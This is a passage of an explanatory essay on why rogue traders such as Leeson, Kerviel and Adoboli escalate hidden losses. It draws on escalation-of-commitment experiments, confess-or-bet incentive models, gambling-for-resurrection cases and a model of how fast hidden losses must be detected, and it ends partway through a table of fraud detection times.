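### What usually stops a trader who is losing

Ordinary chasing is far too weak to ruin a bank by itself. If a trader raised the stake by 5 per cent after each loss, ten losses in a row would make it about 63 per cent larger. Doubling after each loss would make it 1,024 times larger than the original. The studies of honest traders found modest average increases in risk, far smaller than the thirtyfold growth in Kerviel's hidden position during the first half of 2007.

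Coval and Shumway's gap of 4.2 percentage points is an average, so it could mean that most traders became slightly bolder after a loss or that a small minority became reckless. But most traders face some limit on the damage from chasing losses. The 150 stock traders whom Garvey and colleagues followed lost a total of $1.7 million in a year, nearly all of it to trading costs. Their firm made them close every position by the end of the day, so they had to stop chasing losses at four o'clock.

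Floor traders who bet their own money stop when it runs out, if they haven't already given up. Locke and Mann (2015), in *Learning by aspiring professional traders*, followed thousands of new floor traders over six years and found that only about 15 per cent lasted more than a year. They think most of the others left because they had learned they weren't good enough. Those who stayed became willing to risk larger losses as they gained experience, so experience alone doesn't make a trader cautious.

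Leeson had none of these stopping points, since London's money let him hold a losing position for months. A floor trader in Chicago with the same urge to get even would have run out of money long before losing £827 million.

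## Does having made and hidden the loss make it harder to stop?

London's money allowed Leeson to keep betting, and he may have wanted to partly because the losing bets were his own. Closing a losing position means admitting that opening it was a mistake, but a trader who adds to it can go on believing that it will recover. Psychologists use the term self-justification for putting more into a failing choice to avoid admitting, to others or to oneself, that the choice was bad.

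A trader who hides a loss has to keep lying about it. That could make it harder to stop betting, even for a trader with no attachment to the original bet.

### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw tested self-justification on 240 business students. Each played a senior financial executive at a company with falling earnings. The company could give an extra $10 million to only one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The students then saw both divisions' results for the next five years and could split another $20 million between the divisions however they liked.

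To vary responsibility for the first decision, Staw had half the students make it themselves and had the other half read that another executive had made it. He also fixed the results in advance, so the students' judgement had no effect on them. In half the cases the chosen division recovered while the other kept losing money, and in the rest the results were reversed.

On average, students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the $20 million, while the other three groups gave the chosen division roughly $9 million. Among the students who saw the chosen division fail, those who had picked it themselves gave it nearly $4 million more than those who had not. Both groups were looking at the same figures, so they should have divided the money in the same way if they had considered only the company's prospects.

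The experiment was very different from real trading. The money was imaginary, no student had a job to lose, and each made only one further decision. So it can show people persisting with a bad choice, but not raising their stakes after every loss.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only people who had made the first choice and then seen it fail, the condition in which escalation should be strongest. Some participants cut the failing division's share and others split the money about equally. A study of 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but people could escalate without them.

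The most detailed failed replication is by Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They translated Staw's task into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, about 50 per cent more than in the original. Participants gave a little more money to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave (p = 0.83), and there was no sign that it mattered more after a failure (p = 0.70).

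Białek and colleagues calculated that their study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.26 standard deviations between people who had made the first choice and people who hadn't. But self-justification mainly concerns what people do after their choice fails, and only about half the participants, around 180 people, saw the first choice fail. With that many people, the study had the same chance of detecting a gap of roughly 0.37 standard deviations. So it is good evidence against a large effect of responsibility, but it could have missed a small one.

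Staw had also asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it would mix the effect of responsibility with the effect of thinking harder about the figures. If people become committed to a choice by defending it in writing, the omission might explain why they found no effect. Staw's result would then also be less relevant to rogue traders, because nobody asks a trader to defend a position they don't know about.

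More recent results are mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans before collecting data, found partial support for Staw. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for the original experiment in FORRT's database of replications, lists the Polish failure and a mixed result from 2022. Responsibility probably makes some people persist in some circumstances, but the evidence is too inconsistent to support this as an explanation for billion-dollar losses.

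Even where the effect appears, people may not be justifying themselves. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out in *Preference-based escalation* that people who choose a division usually prefer it, whereas those who inherit the choice are a mixture of people who like it and people who don't. Suppose half of all participants favour each division, and everyone gives $13 million to their favourite and $7 million to the other. On average, those who made the first choice will give the chosen division $13 million, and those who inherited the choice will give it $10 million. This $3 million gap arises without anyone trying to justify an earlier decision.

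This simple version would produce the same gap after a success, but in Staw's experiment the gap was much larger after a failure. So preference may be only part of the answer, though it is a plausible part of a trader's behaviour. Leeson may have kept buying Nikkei futures because he still thought the index would rise.

### Self-justification or prospect theory?

Prospect theory can also explain why people persist, but its explanation doesn't depend on whether they made the first decision themselves. Anyone who sees the same loss from the same reference point should be equally tempted to gamble.

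Suppose a trader falls ill while holding a position that is £1 million down, and a colleague takes it over. Self-justification theory predicts that the colleague will find it easy to sell, because the colleague has no mistake to defend. Under prospect theory, the colleague has the same reason to gamble as the original trader if the bank counts the loss against the colleague's own results, but not if those results start from zero.

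| Who decides | Counts results from | Self-justification predicts | Prospect theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader who opened the position | before the loss | more betting | more betting |
| The trader who opened the position | after the loss | more betting | stopping |
| A colleague | before the loss | stopping | more betting |
| A colleague | after the loss | stopping | stopping |

The predictions of prospect theory and self-justification differ only in the middle two rows. An experiment that compares the first row with the last can't show which theory is right, because the responsible person and the newcomer also see the loss differently. In *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, Morgan and Hansen (2006) removed such differences from how the conditions presented the decision, and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better than self-justification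 did. They tested only one setting, so the result doesn't establish which theory better explains traders' behavior.

The Polish experiment doesn't fit either theory well. People who had inherited the first choice behaved like people who had made it, as prospect theory would predict. But neither group favoured the failing division, so there was little escalation for either theory to explain.

We can learn more from the traders' own records about what they might have been trying to justify. Leeson kept betting that the Nikkei would rise even as it fell, as someone defending an original decision would. Adoboli kept changing direction, so he had no single view of the market to defend. He might still have been defending his belief that he was a good trader, but that explanation is hard to test because it would fit almost any bet he made. Prospect theory offers a simpler explanation, which is that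 he wanted to get back to zero and didn't mind which bet got him there.

### New managers and old loans

Researchers can test this outside the laboratory by studying banks, which often have to decide whether to give up on a loan. A bank that expects to lose money on a loan makes a provision, counting the expected loss against its profits. When it gives up hope of repayment, it writes the loan off. The managers who approved the loan have a reason to delay both steps.

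Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. If managers were reluctant to admit their own mistakes, banks should have recognised more bad loans after senior managers left. Turnover among senior managers did predict higher provisions for bad loans and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which makes it less likely that bad loans had driven the managers out.

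Bankers sometimes lose their jobs over bad loans. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017), in *Credit and Punishment*, used data on nearly 1,500 corporate bankers from 1994 to 2014 and found that they were more likely to leave after one of their borrowers defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating cut. A board might also replace its managers because it already suspects the bank has losses to clear up. The new managers would then be carrying out the board's wishes, whatever their predecessors had felt about the loans.

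Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids much of this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives leave at retirement age, so their departures don't depend on how the bank is doing. New chief executives still set aside more money for future bad loans and cut lending.

That makes it more likely that the change of manager caused the extra provisions, but it doesn't show why. New managers can blame a large loss on their predecessors, and recording it early can make later results look better, so they may exaggerate bad loans as well as admit them. They may also be more cautious than their predecessors, or look at the loans more carefully because they don't know them.

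All these explanations support much the same practice. Someone other than the person who opened a losing position should decide whether to keep it, and the old loss should not count against the new person's results. DuBois (2011) notes in *The catch-22 of catching a rogue trader*, which draws on an interview with Staw, that people trying to dig themselves out of a hole make decisions that an outside observer could clearly see are bad.

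The direct evidence for separating the first decision from later ones is modest. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this remedy in a working organisation and found only conditional support. The 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, which had mixed results, also examined whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation. An alternative is to keep the same person in charge but hold them accountable for how they decide, or for the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that a 2021 replication of earlier findings on this kind of accountability failed, although the researchers followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could.

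The outsider must also have no earlier decisions of their own to defend. Krawiec's account of Barings suggests that a manager who hired the trader, praised the results and approved the funding is a poor choice. The remedy works only for positions that somebody else can see, so it can't help with a hidden loss.

### Does lying become easier?

In 2016, the neuroscientist Neil Garrett and colleagues published an experiment on whether people become more dishonest with practice. Eighty volunteers looked at pictures of jars of pennies and advised an unseen partner on how much money each jar contained. In some rounds, the adviser earned more if the partner's estimate was too high, which gave the adviser a reason to exaggerate.

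When exaggerating benefited the advisers, they exaggerated slightly at first and more as the rounds went on. This did not happen when it benefited only their partner. Some volunteers gave their advice inside a brain scanner. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, rose when they lied, but less as they continued. A larger drop in this response predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next decision. Garrett and colleagues concluded that people get used to lying, so a lie of the same size troubles them less.

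The amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so the scans are only indirect evidence of what the volunteers felt. They may have grown bored, or learned that exaggerating had no consequences. They also gained very little by lying, and nobody faced dismissal or prison.

Dishonesty doesn't always grow in small steps either. In four experiments on bribery, published in 2017, the psychologist Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose severe corruption when they could do so immediately than when they began with something milder. A few decisions about bribes are quite different from the dozens of estimates of pennies in Garrett's experiment, but the result counts against a general rule that small lies lead to large ones.

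Rogue traders told larger lies over time, but that doesn't show that they had become used to lying. A trader needs larger fictitious trades to hide a €30 billion position than a €140 million one, however guilty he feels. When Adoboli told the court that he had become "de-sensitised", he was talking about the size of his trades, not about lying. To tell whether lying had become easier, we would need to know how a trader felt about hiding the same amount in the first month and in the twentieth.

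### More to confess each week

Even if lying never gets easier, a trader who hides a loss has more to own up to as time passes. Suppose a trader loses £200,000, hides it with a fictitious trade and never bets on the market again. If the bank checks trades after a week, the trader has to cancel the false trade and enter a new one every week. After a year the loss is still £200,000, but the trader has made 52 false entries and perhaps invented several answers for colleagues who asked about them.

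Now suppose another trader also loses £200,000, then makes five bets in one afternoon, each equal to the total loss so far, and loses them all. The loss is now £6.4 million. If the trader hides all of it that evening with one fictitious trade, there is only one lie to confess.

In the real cases, the loss and the number of lies both grew, so their effects are hard to separate. Leeson said the consequences of owning up would have been worse for him each year, but his hidden loss was growing too, and we can't tell how much of this was due to the size of the loss and how much to the length of the deception.

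A trader who wins the money back has still lied about losing it. When Leeson recovered his losses in July 1993, he still had a year of deception to explain. DuBois reports Staw's warning that harsher penalties for mistakes may discourage traders from reporting small errors. A trader who has recovered the money would be similarly reluctant to report what happened, because they would have to explain how they recovered it.

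This gives a trader a reason to stay silent, but not to bet more. The trader in the first example could keep replacing the false trade for years without risking another pound. But hiding the loss takes work and it could be discovered any day, while winning the money back would at least let the trader stop making new false entries. A trader who has ruled out confessing may therefore see a large bet as the quickest way to end the deception.

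## When does a bigger bet serve the trader's own interest?

Even an unbiased trader can decide not to confess, because the trader keeps the job if the next bet succeeds and the bank bears most of the loss if it fails.

### Confess or bet?

The choice depends on how much the trader values three outcomes. W is the value of recovering the loss and keeping the job, C is the value of confessing now, and P is the value of being caught later by the bank. Normally W is the highest and P the lowest. The units are arbitrary, so we can set W at 100 and P at 0. C might be 40 if the trader would lose the job by confessing but avoid prison.

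A trader who keeps betting ends up with W with probability q, and with P otherwise. On average, betting on is better than confessing if

q × W + (1 − q) × P > C, which gives q > (C − P)/(W − P).

A trader who values confession at 40 will therefore keep betting as long as the chance of recovery, q, is above 40 per cent, even if the bet loses money on average. At fair odds, q equals (K − L)/K, so we can calculate how attractive confession must be to stop the trader betting at different sizes of loss.

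| Hidden loss | Loss capacity | Chance of recovery | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £208m | £830m | 75% | 75 |
| £6m | £830m | 99% | 99 |
| £6m | £24m | 75% | 75 |
| £6m | £12m | 50% | 50 |

The first two rows use Leeson's figures. With £208 million to hide, he would have confessed only if confessing left him with more than three-quarters of what a full recovery was worth to him. With £6 million to hide, he would have confessed only if it had almost no consequences for him.

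The inequality does not include the bank's potential loss. A trader hiding £208 million with a capacity of £830 million faces the same choice as one hiding £6 million with a capacity of £24 million, although failure costs the first bank about 35 times as much. Prospect theory could not easily explain why someone who looked ahead would risk £830 million to recover £6 million. The inequality can explain this if the trader expects the same punishment for either loss.

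Lowering the trader's capacity makes confession more attractive, as the last row of the table shows. Bertomeu (2008) finds another advantage in a model of managers who can take very large gambles. Reducing the largest loss a manager can cause benefits the employer, because when gambles are unlimited, the employer cannot motivate the manager to do more than the minimum.

Harsher punishment deters traders with large hidden losses more than those with small ones. If P, the value of getting caught, were −1,000, betting on with £208 million to hide would be worth −176, and almost any confession would be better. With £6 million to hide, betting on would still be worth 92, because the trader would almost certainly escape the punishment. Harsher punishment also works only if traders who confess are spared it. If they are treated the same as those who are caught, C equals P, and any chance of recovery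 is worth taking.

### Does a larger loss bring a larger punishment?

All these figures depend on P being the same however much the trader loses. If the punishment grew in proportion to the loss, the trader would have much less reason to gamble. Suppose every £10 million lost takes one point off the trader's 100. Confessing to £208 million would leave 79 points. Betting again would leave 100 points three times out of four and 17 points otherwise, which also averages 79. At fair odds the trader would gain nothing by betting again, and at slightly unfavourable odds the trader would do better to confess.

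Prison sentences have not grown in proportion to losses. The five largest cases that Roberts describes cost between $1.1 billion and $6.9 billion, and the traders received sentences of between four and eight years. The largest loss was more than six times the smallest, but the longest sentence was only twice the shortest. Even if sentences had risen steadily from the smallest loss to the largest, each extra $1 billion would have added only about eight months. Adoboli received seven years for losing $2.3 billion. Kerviel lost three times as much, but because no sentence exceeded eight years, his was at most one year longer.

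Five court sentences suggest that a trader who has already lost $1 billion risks little extra punishment by losing another billion. They can't establish a rule, because they come from several countries and were for different offences.

Traders can't repay more than they have, even if their debt to the bank could keep growing with the loss. A French court at first ordered Kerviel to repay the full loss, which Roberts calculates would have taken him 49,000 years in a job paying $140,000 a year. Half that debt would still have been far beyond his means.

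However, the punishment is not the same for every size of loss. Kerviel received only a reprimand for his €10 million position in 2005. Krawiec describes Howard Rubin, a Merrill Lynch trader who lost $377 million in 1987. The American securities regulator suspended him from the industry for nine months, and he later joined Bear Stearns, another large investment bank. Paul Mozer, by contrast, spent four months in prison and received a lifetime ban for submitting false bids. These two cases fit the idea that punishment depends more on the deception than on the amount lost, though two cases are very little evidence.

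So P probably drops steeply at some point and then levels off. A trader who has not reached that point has something to lose by continuing, but one who has passed it may be personally no worse off after losing another £100 million. Leeson thought he had passed it by the end of his third year, when owning up would have meant a criminal case.

### Failing savings banks

Economists often illustrate gambling for resurrection with American savings banks in the 1980s. These banks had lent to home buyers at fixed interest rates for decades, using deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, the banks had to pay savers more than the old mortgages earned. Many soon owed more than their assets were worth.

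A government fund insured the deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money from a failing bank. The fund couldn't afford to close every insolvent bank, and regulators let many stay open. In 1982, Congress let savings banks make riskier loans.

For example, a bank might owe its depositors $100 million and have assets worth $95 million. If the regulators close it, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund pays $5 million. Suppose the owners can instead invest in property that has an even chance of raising the assets to $110 million or cutting them to $70 million. On average, the investment loses $5 million. But the owners get $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so on average they gain $5 million. The insurance fund's average cost rises from $5 million to $15 million.

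The economist Benjamin Esty later found some support for this account. Savings banks with shareholders had more variable profits than those without, as we would expect if shareholders wanted to gamble at the insurance fund's expense. But shareholder-owned banks may also have differed in other ways, such as having more ambitious managers.

In 1993, George Akerlof and Paul Romer offered a rival explanation, arguing that many owners were looting their banks rather than trying to save them. The owners took money out through dividends, salaries and deals with friends, and expected the government to cover the debts. Some of the loans were so bad that they would have failed even if the economy had done well. Such loans could not work as a gamble for resurrection, which needs some chance of success, but they could still serve an owner who only needed time to take the money.

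Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, economists at the agency that insures American bank deposits, put the total cost of the savings and loan crisis at about $153 billion, but this figure combines losses from high interest rates, gambling and looting, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Some banks could also gamble without making a new bet, by keeping their old mortgages and waiting for interest rates to fall.

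Unlike a rogue trader, these banks didn't always need to hide their losses. Regulators knew that many were insolvent and let them stay open. So the incentive to make bigger bets can exist without concealment, as long as somebody else pays for failure and nobody closes the bank.

### Leaders who prolong lost wars

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applies the same idea to political leaders. A leader usually knows much more than the public about the chances of winning a war. The public can't easily tell whether starting it was sensible, so it judges the leader by the result.

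Removing leaders who lose wars discourages them from starting reckless ones, but it also gives a losing leader a reason to keep fighting. Peace would mean losing office, while another offensive might bring victory. The leader may therefore prolong a war that a well-informed public would end. Because the public judges by results, it also sometimes removes a good leader who was unlucky. A bank that dismissed every trader who reported a loss would have similar problems.

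Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when everybody has the same information. In their model, a leader stays in office with the support of more than half of n influential people. If each of them supports the leader with probability s, then

chance of staying in office ≈ Φ(√n × (s − ½)),

where Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution.

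Their illustration uses 200 supporters. If ending the war now would give the leader a 40 per cent chance of each person's support, the formula gives an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. A risky offensive might raise support to 55 per cent or cut it to 25 per cent, with equal probability. Average support would still be 40 per cent, but the leader's chance of staying in office would rise to 38 per cent. A leader who starts with 60 per cent support should avoid an equally risky offensive, since it would cut the chance of staying in office from 92 to 62 per cent.

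This leader takes risks when losing and avoids them when winning, as prospect theory would predict, but does so because they need a majority, not because of how they feel about losses. A trader whose job depends on getting back to zero would behave similarly.

Goemans and Fey test their model on Germany's decision, around the start of 1917, to let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. They write that German leaders were desperate for a peace that would satisfy their supporters at home, and knew the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain understood the danger but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. Goemans and Fey think voters' ignorance of the leaders' information or character doesn't explain the episode well, which counts against Downs and Rocke's mechanism.

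The German case is less clear evidence of gambling for resurrection than it seems. The head of the German naval staff had predicted that the submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could make much difference. Leaders who believed him may simply have overestimated their chances. Goemans and Fey also acknowledge that leaders may take a reckless gamble for other reasons, such as showing their resolve.

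It also matters whether leaders who lose wars lose power. Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992), in *War and the Fate of Regimes*, studied whether wars between 1816 and 1975 led to the violent overthrow of governments. Goemans and Fey cite this and later work as evidence that a war's outcome can affect a leader's hold on power. But this evidence doesn't show that a small defeat is as bad for the leader as a large one. Goemans had argued in a 2000 book, *War and Punishment*, that small and large defeats are equally bad for leaders of moderately repressive governments in particular, who risk exile, prison or death after either.

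### Who is most tempted to gamble?

The confession inequality applies to a trader who is already hiding a loss. Economists have also modelled why traders are tempted to gamble, and they disagree about whether the temptation requires an earlier loss.

DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi (2014), in *Risking Other People's Money*, consider a manager who can slack off or pocket some of the firm's cash. The manager can also raise short-term profits by exposing the firm to a rare disaster, for example by selling insurance against a financial crash. To discourage slacking, the firm has to cut the manager's promised future pay after poor results. A disaster would wipe out whatever promised pay remains, so these cuts leave the manager with less to lose by gambling.

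Let ρ be the extra profit from gambling each year, and let λ be the manager's personal gain from each unit of profit. Let δ be the yearly chance of disaster and w the value of the manager's promised pay. The manager will gamble if the yearly gain is greater than the expected loss:

λρ > δw, or w < λρ/δ.

In DeMarzo and colleagues' example, a perfectly run firm is worth 100, λ is 1, ρ is 2 and δ, the chance of disaster, is 5 per cent. The manager gambles if promised pay falls below 1 × 2/0.05 = 40. If disasters were half as likely, deterring the gamble would take promised pay of 80, because the manager would be less likely to suffer for taking the risk.

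The firm could keep promised pay above 40 whatever happened, but this would cost money and weaken the penalty for slacking. Even the best contract therefore leaves managers with a reason to gamble after a run of poor results. A bonus can help if the firm can recognise a disaster, such as a crisis that ruins its competitors. A manager with promised pay of 30 might receive another 10 if the firm survives. But the weakest performers lose their right to the bonus and gamble anyway.

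The model only partly fits known rogue traders. It concerns managers whose poor results the firm can see, but Krawiec points out that Leeson, Mozer and Jett were star traders before their firms discovered what they had done. Barings was about to pay Leeson £450,000 for 1994. He had little to lose from a bigger bet only if he expected to lose the bonus and his career anyway because of the hidden loss.

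*Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) studies fund managers who want investors to think them skilled. Such a manager may give up good investments for ones that lose money on average but usually show a profit. The best way to do this is to take a hidden risk of a rare, large loss. Managers are more likely to do so if they are impatient, if their skills would work equally well with much more money, and if they can earn a high profit for the risk they take. Talented managers can still be tempted, because a reputation for skill is worth more to someone who can invest a large inflow of money well.

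A bigger bet can serve a trader's interest even without an earlier loss. Makarov and Plantin propose reducing the temptation by adjusting when managers are paid, based on their record so far. Krawiec notes that banks also supervise their star traders less closely, which makes it easier for a star to take the risks that keep up the reputation. Leeson's return to the secret account in July 1993 fits this pattern.

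*Rogue traders* (Dong, Guasoni and Mayerhofer, 2023) models a trader who gambles because colleagues share the losses if the bet fails. Each trader manages part of the firm's capital and keeps a fixed share of the profits and losses on that part. A dishonest trader can secretly bet all of the firm's capital, with a large chance of a small gain and a small chance of bankrupting the firm. If the bet succeeds, only that trader is credited with the gain.

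Suppose a firm has £100 million and one trader manages £10 million of it. The trader makes a secret bet with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the firm and a 99 per cent chance of gaining £1.01 million. The firm's average gain is zero. The trader's £10 million grows to £11.01 million if the bet succeeds and falls to nothing if it fails, which averages £10.9 million. The trader's average gain of £0.9 million comes from colleagues, whose £90 million is also at risk. A trader who managed all £100 million would gain nothing on average and would refuse the bet because of the risk.

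Dong and colleagues calculate the share of capital below which a trader starts to cheat. In their main example, the firm has two equally skilled traders who expect the business to last three years on average. Their formula gives a threshold of about 43 per cent for a trader whose colleague is honest. The threshold is lower if both can cheat. In their simulations, about 5 per cent of such firms went bankrupt before they could close for other reasons.

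Traders in this model share in ordinary losses as well as profits, so making them repay past bonuses after a loss wouldn't necessarily keep them honest. More skilled and more cautious traders cheat less. A longer time horizon lowers the threshold, but total cheating rises because traders have more time to cheat.

| | Who is most tempted | Earlier poor results needed? | What reduces the temptation |
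|---|---|---|---|
| DeMarzo and colleagues | A manager with little promised pay left | Yes | More promised pay, or a bonus for surviving a disaster |
| Makarov and Plantin | An impatient manager who would gain a lot from looking skilled | No | Adjusting the dates of pay to the manager's record |
| Dong and colleagues | A trader with a small share of the firm's capital | No | A larger share, more skill or greater caution |

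Dong and colleagues' model fits the start of Kerviel's story better than the other two. He was a junior trader with a tiny share of his bank's capital, and he had no known loss when he made his first fictitious trades. But almost every trader at a large bank has a tiny share, and most are not known to have cheated. The full solution covers only two traders, so we can't use it to estimate how much cheating to expect among 2,000. In the model, cheating also disappears once traders are cautious enough to regard losing everything as unacceptable, which economists often consider a normal level of caution.

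Neither this model nor the one with promised pay explains why a trader would keep doubling the stake. Dong and colleagues' traders cheat only as much as they need to bring their share of the capital back to the threshold. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the gamble has a fixed size. The confession inequality explains doubling better, because a trader who has to get back to zero and expects the same punishment for any failure should make large bets when the odds are poor. Doubling would also suit a manager who wanted to look skilled.

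### Can ordinary risk limits stop this?

Banks often limit a trader's value at risk, the loss that their positions should exceed on only, say, 1 day in 100. A stricter measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss on those worst days. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) shows that neither limit restrains a trader who cares less and less about each further pound of loss. Suppose the average loss on the worst 1 per cent of days must not exceed £10 million. A trader could run a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing £100 million or a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing £1 billion, and either would roughly meet the limit. If the punishment is the same for both, the trader prefers the second because it is less likely to happen. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) found that a strict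 limit can work if the bank checks it throughout the trading period. But it may fail if the trader can use derivatives such as options, and it can't limit positions the bank doesn't know about.

### What calculation doesn't explain

A trader can compare q with (C − P)/(W − P) only if he knows q, which depends on his loss capacity, and Leeson couldn't have known his. Suppose confession was worth 60 to him when he was hiding losses of £208 million. He should have kept betting if his capacity was £830 million (a 75 per cent chance of recovery) but confessed if it was £350 million (41 per cent).

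Traders are also likely to overestimate their ability to predict the market. Krawiec gives the example of Robert Citron, who invested public money for Orange County in California and lost $1.5 billion. When an investment banker asked him what would happen if interest rates rose, he answered that they wouldn't. Asked how he knew, he said, "I am one of the largest investors in America." A trader this confident might think q was 90 per cent when it was really 40 per cent. The inequality would still describe the trader's decision, but the decision would be based on a wrong estimate of q.

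Krawiec thinks that many, if not most, attempts to get around a bank's limits are rational. A cautious trader who earns less than colleagues can also lose a bonus or a job. This helps explain an early gamble, but it is less convincing when a trader could report a modest loss and keep working, as Rubin eventually did after a very large one.

Iguchi's confession is harder to explain, since nobody had exposed him. Roberts writes that the strain had worn him down and that his marriage had collapsed. We could add this strain to the inequality as a drawback of hiding the loss, which would make further betting less attractive. By July 1995, he may also have been running out of securities to sell. In that case q was low, and the inequality would predict a confession even without the strain. His conduct fits both explanations, and nobody measured beforehand how he valued confession. If we choose the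 values of W, C and P only after seeing what a trader did, the inequality can fit almost any decision.

Adoboli's email is easier to reconcile with self-interest. He sent it after an accountant asked for names he couldn't supply. By then he had almost no chance of recovering the loss unnoticed, so confessing made sense even if it was only slightly better for him than being caught.

Some traders can also look successful without winning a bet. Krawiec reports that Jett's real trades lost $100 million, while his fictitious ones showed a profit of $350 million and earned him a $9 million bonus. As long as nobody checked the fictitious trades, he did not need to win the money back by betting.

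Kerviel had the opposite problem at the end of 2007, when he was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion. Letting it appear in his results at €25 million a year would have taken 60 years. Losing the money on purpose would have been faster. A trader who wanted only to keep his job might have done that, or made no more large bets while he looked for a way to hide the profit. Kerviel instead built a €49 billion position. A fall of about 3 per cent would wipe out the profit, and any further fall would leave him with a loss to hide.

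## How soon must a hidden loss be found, and what would make a trader confess?

Singapore's inspectors estimated that if Barings had stopped Leeson at the end of January 1995, a month before it collapsed, its loss would have been about a quarter of the final figure. Brown and Steenbeek report that the inspectors thought Barings could probably have absorbed that loss and stayed independent. A quarter of the final £827 million is about £207 million, less than the roughly £350 million of capital Barings had on its books.

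Stopping him a month earlier still would have saved almost nothing more, because the hidden loss was already £208 million at the end of December. Stopping him at the end of 1993 would have limited it to £23 million. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, most of the net losses came in the last two weeks of February 1995, so a delay of one month at that point was enough to ruin Barings.

### A model of growth and detection

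Suppose a hidden loss starts at L and grows at a steady rate g, so after t years it is L × e^(gt). Suppose also that the bank's detection rate, the rate at which it finds such losses, is a constant h per year. The chance that the loss is still hidden after t years is then e^(−ht), and the average time to detection is 1/h years. For example, a detection rate of 4 a year means the bank takes three months on average to find the loss.

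To get the average loss at discovery, we multiply the size of the loss at each moment by the chance that the bank finds it then, and add up the results:

average loss = ∫ L e^(gt) × h e^(−ht) dt = L × h/(h − g).

The average loss is finite only if h is greater than g. Otherwise, the loss grows at least as fast as its chance of staying hidden shrinks.

Leeson's hidden loss grew ninefold in 1994, so g was about 2.2 a year. At that rate, the average loss would stay finite only if a bank found hidden losses in under five and a half months on average. The table starts from a hidden loss of £2 million, roughly what Leeson had at the end of 1992. The third column assumes the trader can hide and fund no more than £830 million.

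| Average time to detection | Average loss, no cap | Average loss, capped at £830m | Chance that the loss passes £208m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (h = 12) | £2.4m | £2.4m | almost nil |
| 3 months (h = 4) | £4.4m | £4.4m | 1 in 4,600 |
| 4.8 months (h = 2.5) | £16.7m | £10m | 1 in 200 |
| 6 months (h = 2) | no finite value | £18m | 1 in 68 |
| 1 year (h = 1) | no finite value | £97m | 1 in 8 |

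A few very large losses account for most of these averages. If detection takes a year on average, half of the traders lose less than about £9 million, but one in eight loses more than £208 million. The chance that the loss passes x before the bank finds it is (L/x)^(h/g). This is a power law, which makes extreme losses much more common than a bell-shaped distribution would.

Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, found a similar excess of extreme cases in data on companies' misstated accounts. Their explanation is that each time the monitor misses a manager's fraud, the manager becomes more confident that the monitor is ineffective, and the frauds grow steeply.

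Steady growth only roughly describes the real cases. Leeson's loss roughly quadrupled in the first eight weeks of 1995. At that pace, a bank would have to find such losses in under six weeks on average. Iguchi's loss grew much more slowly, so the average could have been as long as 15 months.

The detection rate is also lower than the number of checks, because some checks fail. If a bank checks every month and each check has a 20 per cent chance of finding the loss, h is about 2.4, which is barely enough for a loss growing as fast as Leeson's did in 1994. In January 1995 the auditors found a discrepancy in his accounts. According to the National Library Board, he told them it came from a trade between Barings and an American investment firm, and showed them a doctored payment statement.

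### A growth rate taken from a failure

The figure of 2.2 comes from a trader who failed, so it exaggerates how fast hidden losses grow on average. Suppose many traders each hide a loss of £2 million. Once a month, each bets the amount of the hidden loss at fair, even odds, and stops after winning. After seven months, 127 out of 128 have recovered the money. The remaining trader has a hidden loss of £256 million.

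An investigator who studied only that trader would see a loss that doubled every month, which is a growth rate of 8.3 a year. But the average loss across all 128 traders is still £2 million, because the bets are at fair odds.

If the bank had checked after one month, it would have found 64 of these traders with hidden losses of £4 million each. The total is £256 million either way. At fair odds, then, early detection prevents ruinous losses but doesn't reduce the average loss. A bank can survive a series of £4 million losses spread over several years more easily than a single loss of £256 million. A bank that improves its checks may also seem to have more fraud, because it catches people who would otherwise have won the money back unnoticed.

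In practice, trading costs probably make the average hidden loss grow, though much more slowly than Leeson's did. His loss also included the cost of the false profits he reported. A bank can't tell in advance which traders will have a losing run, so it still needs to check often enough to catch those whose losses are multiplying.

### How long do workplace frauds last?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes the largest collection of figures on this. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025.

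| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
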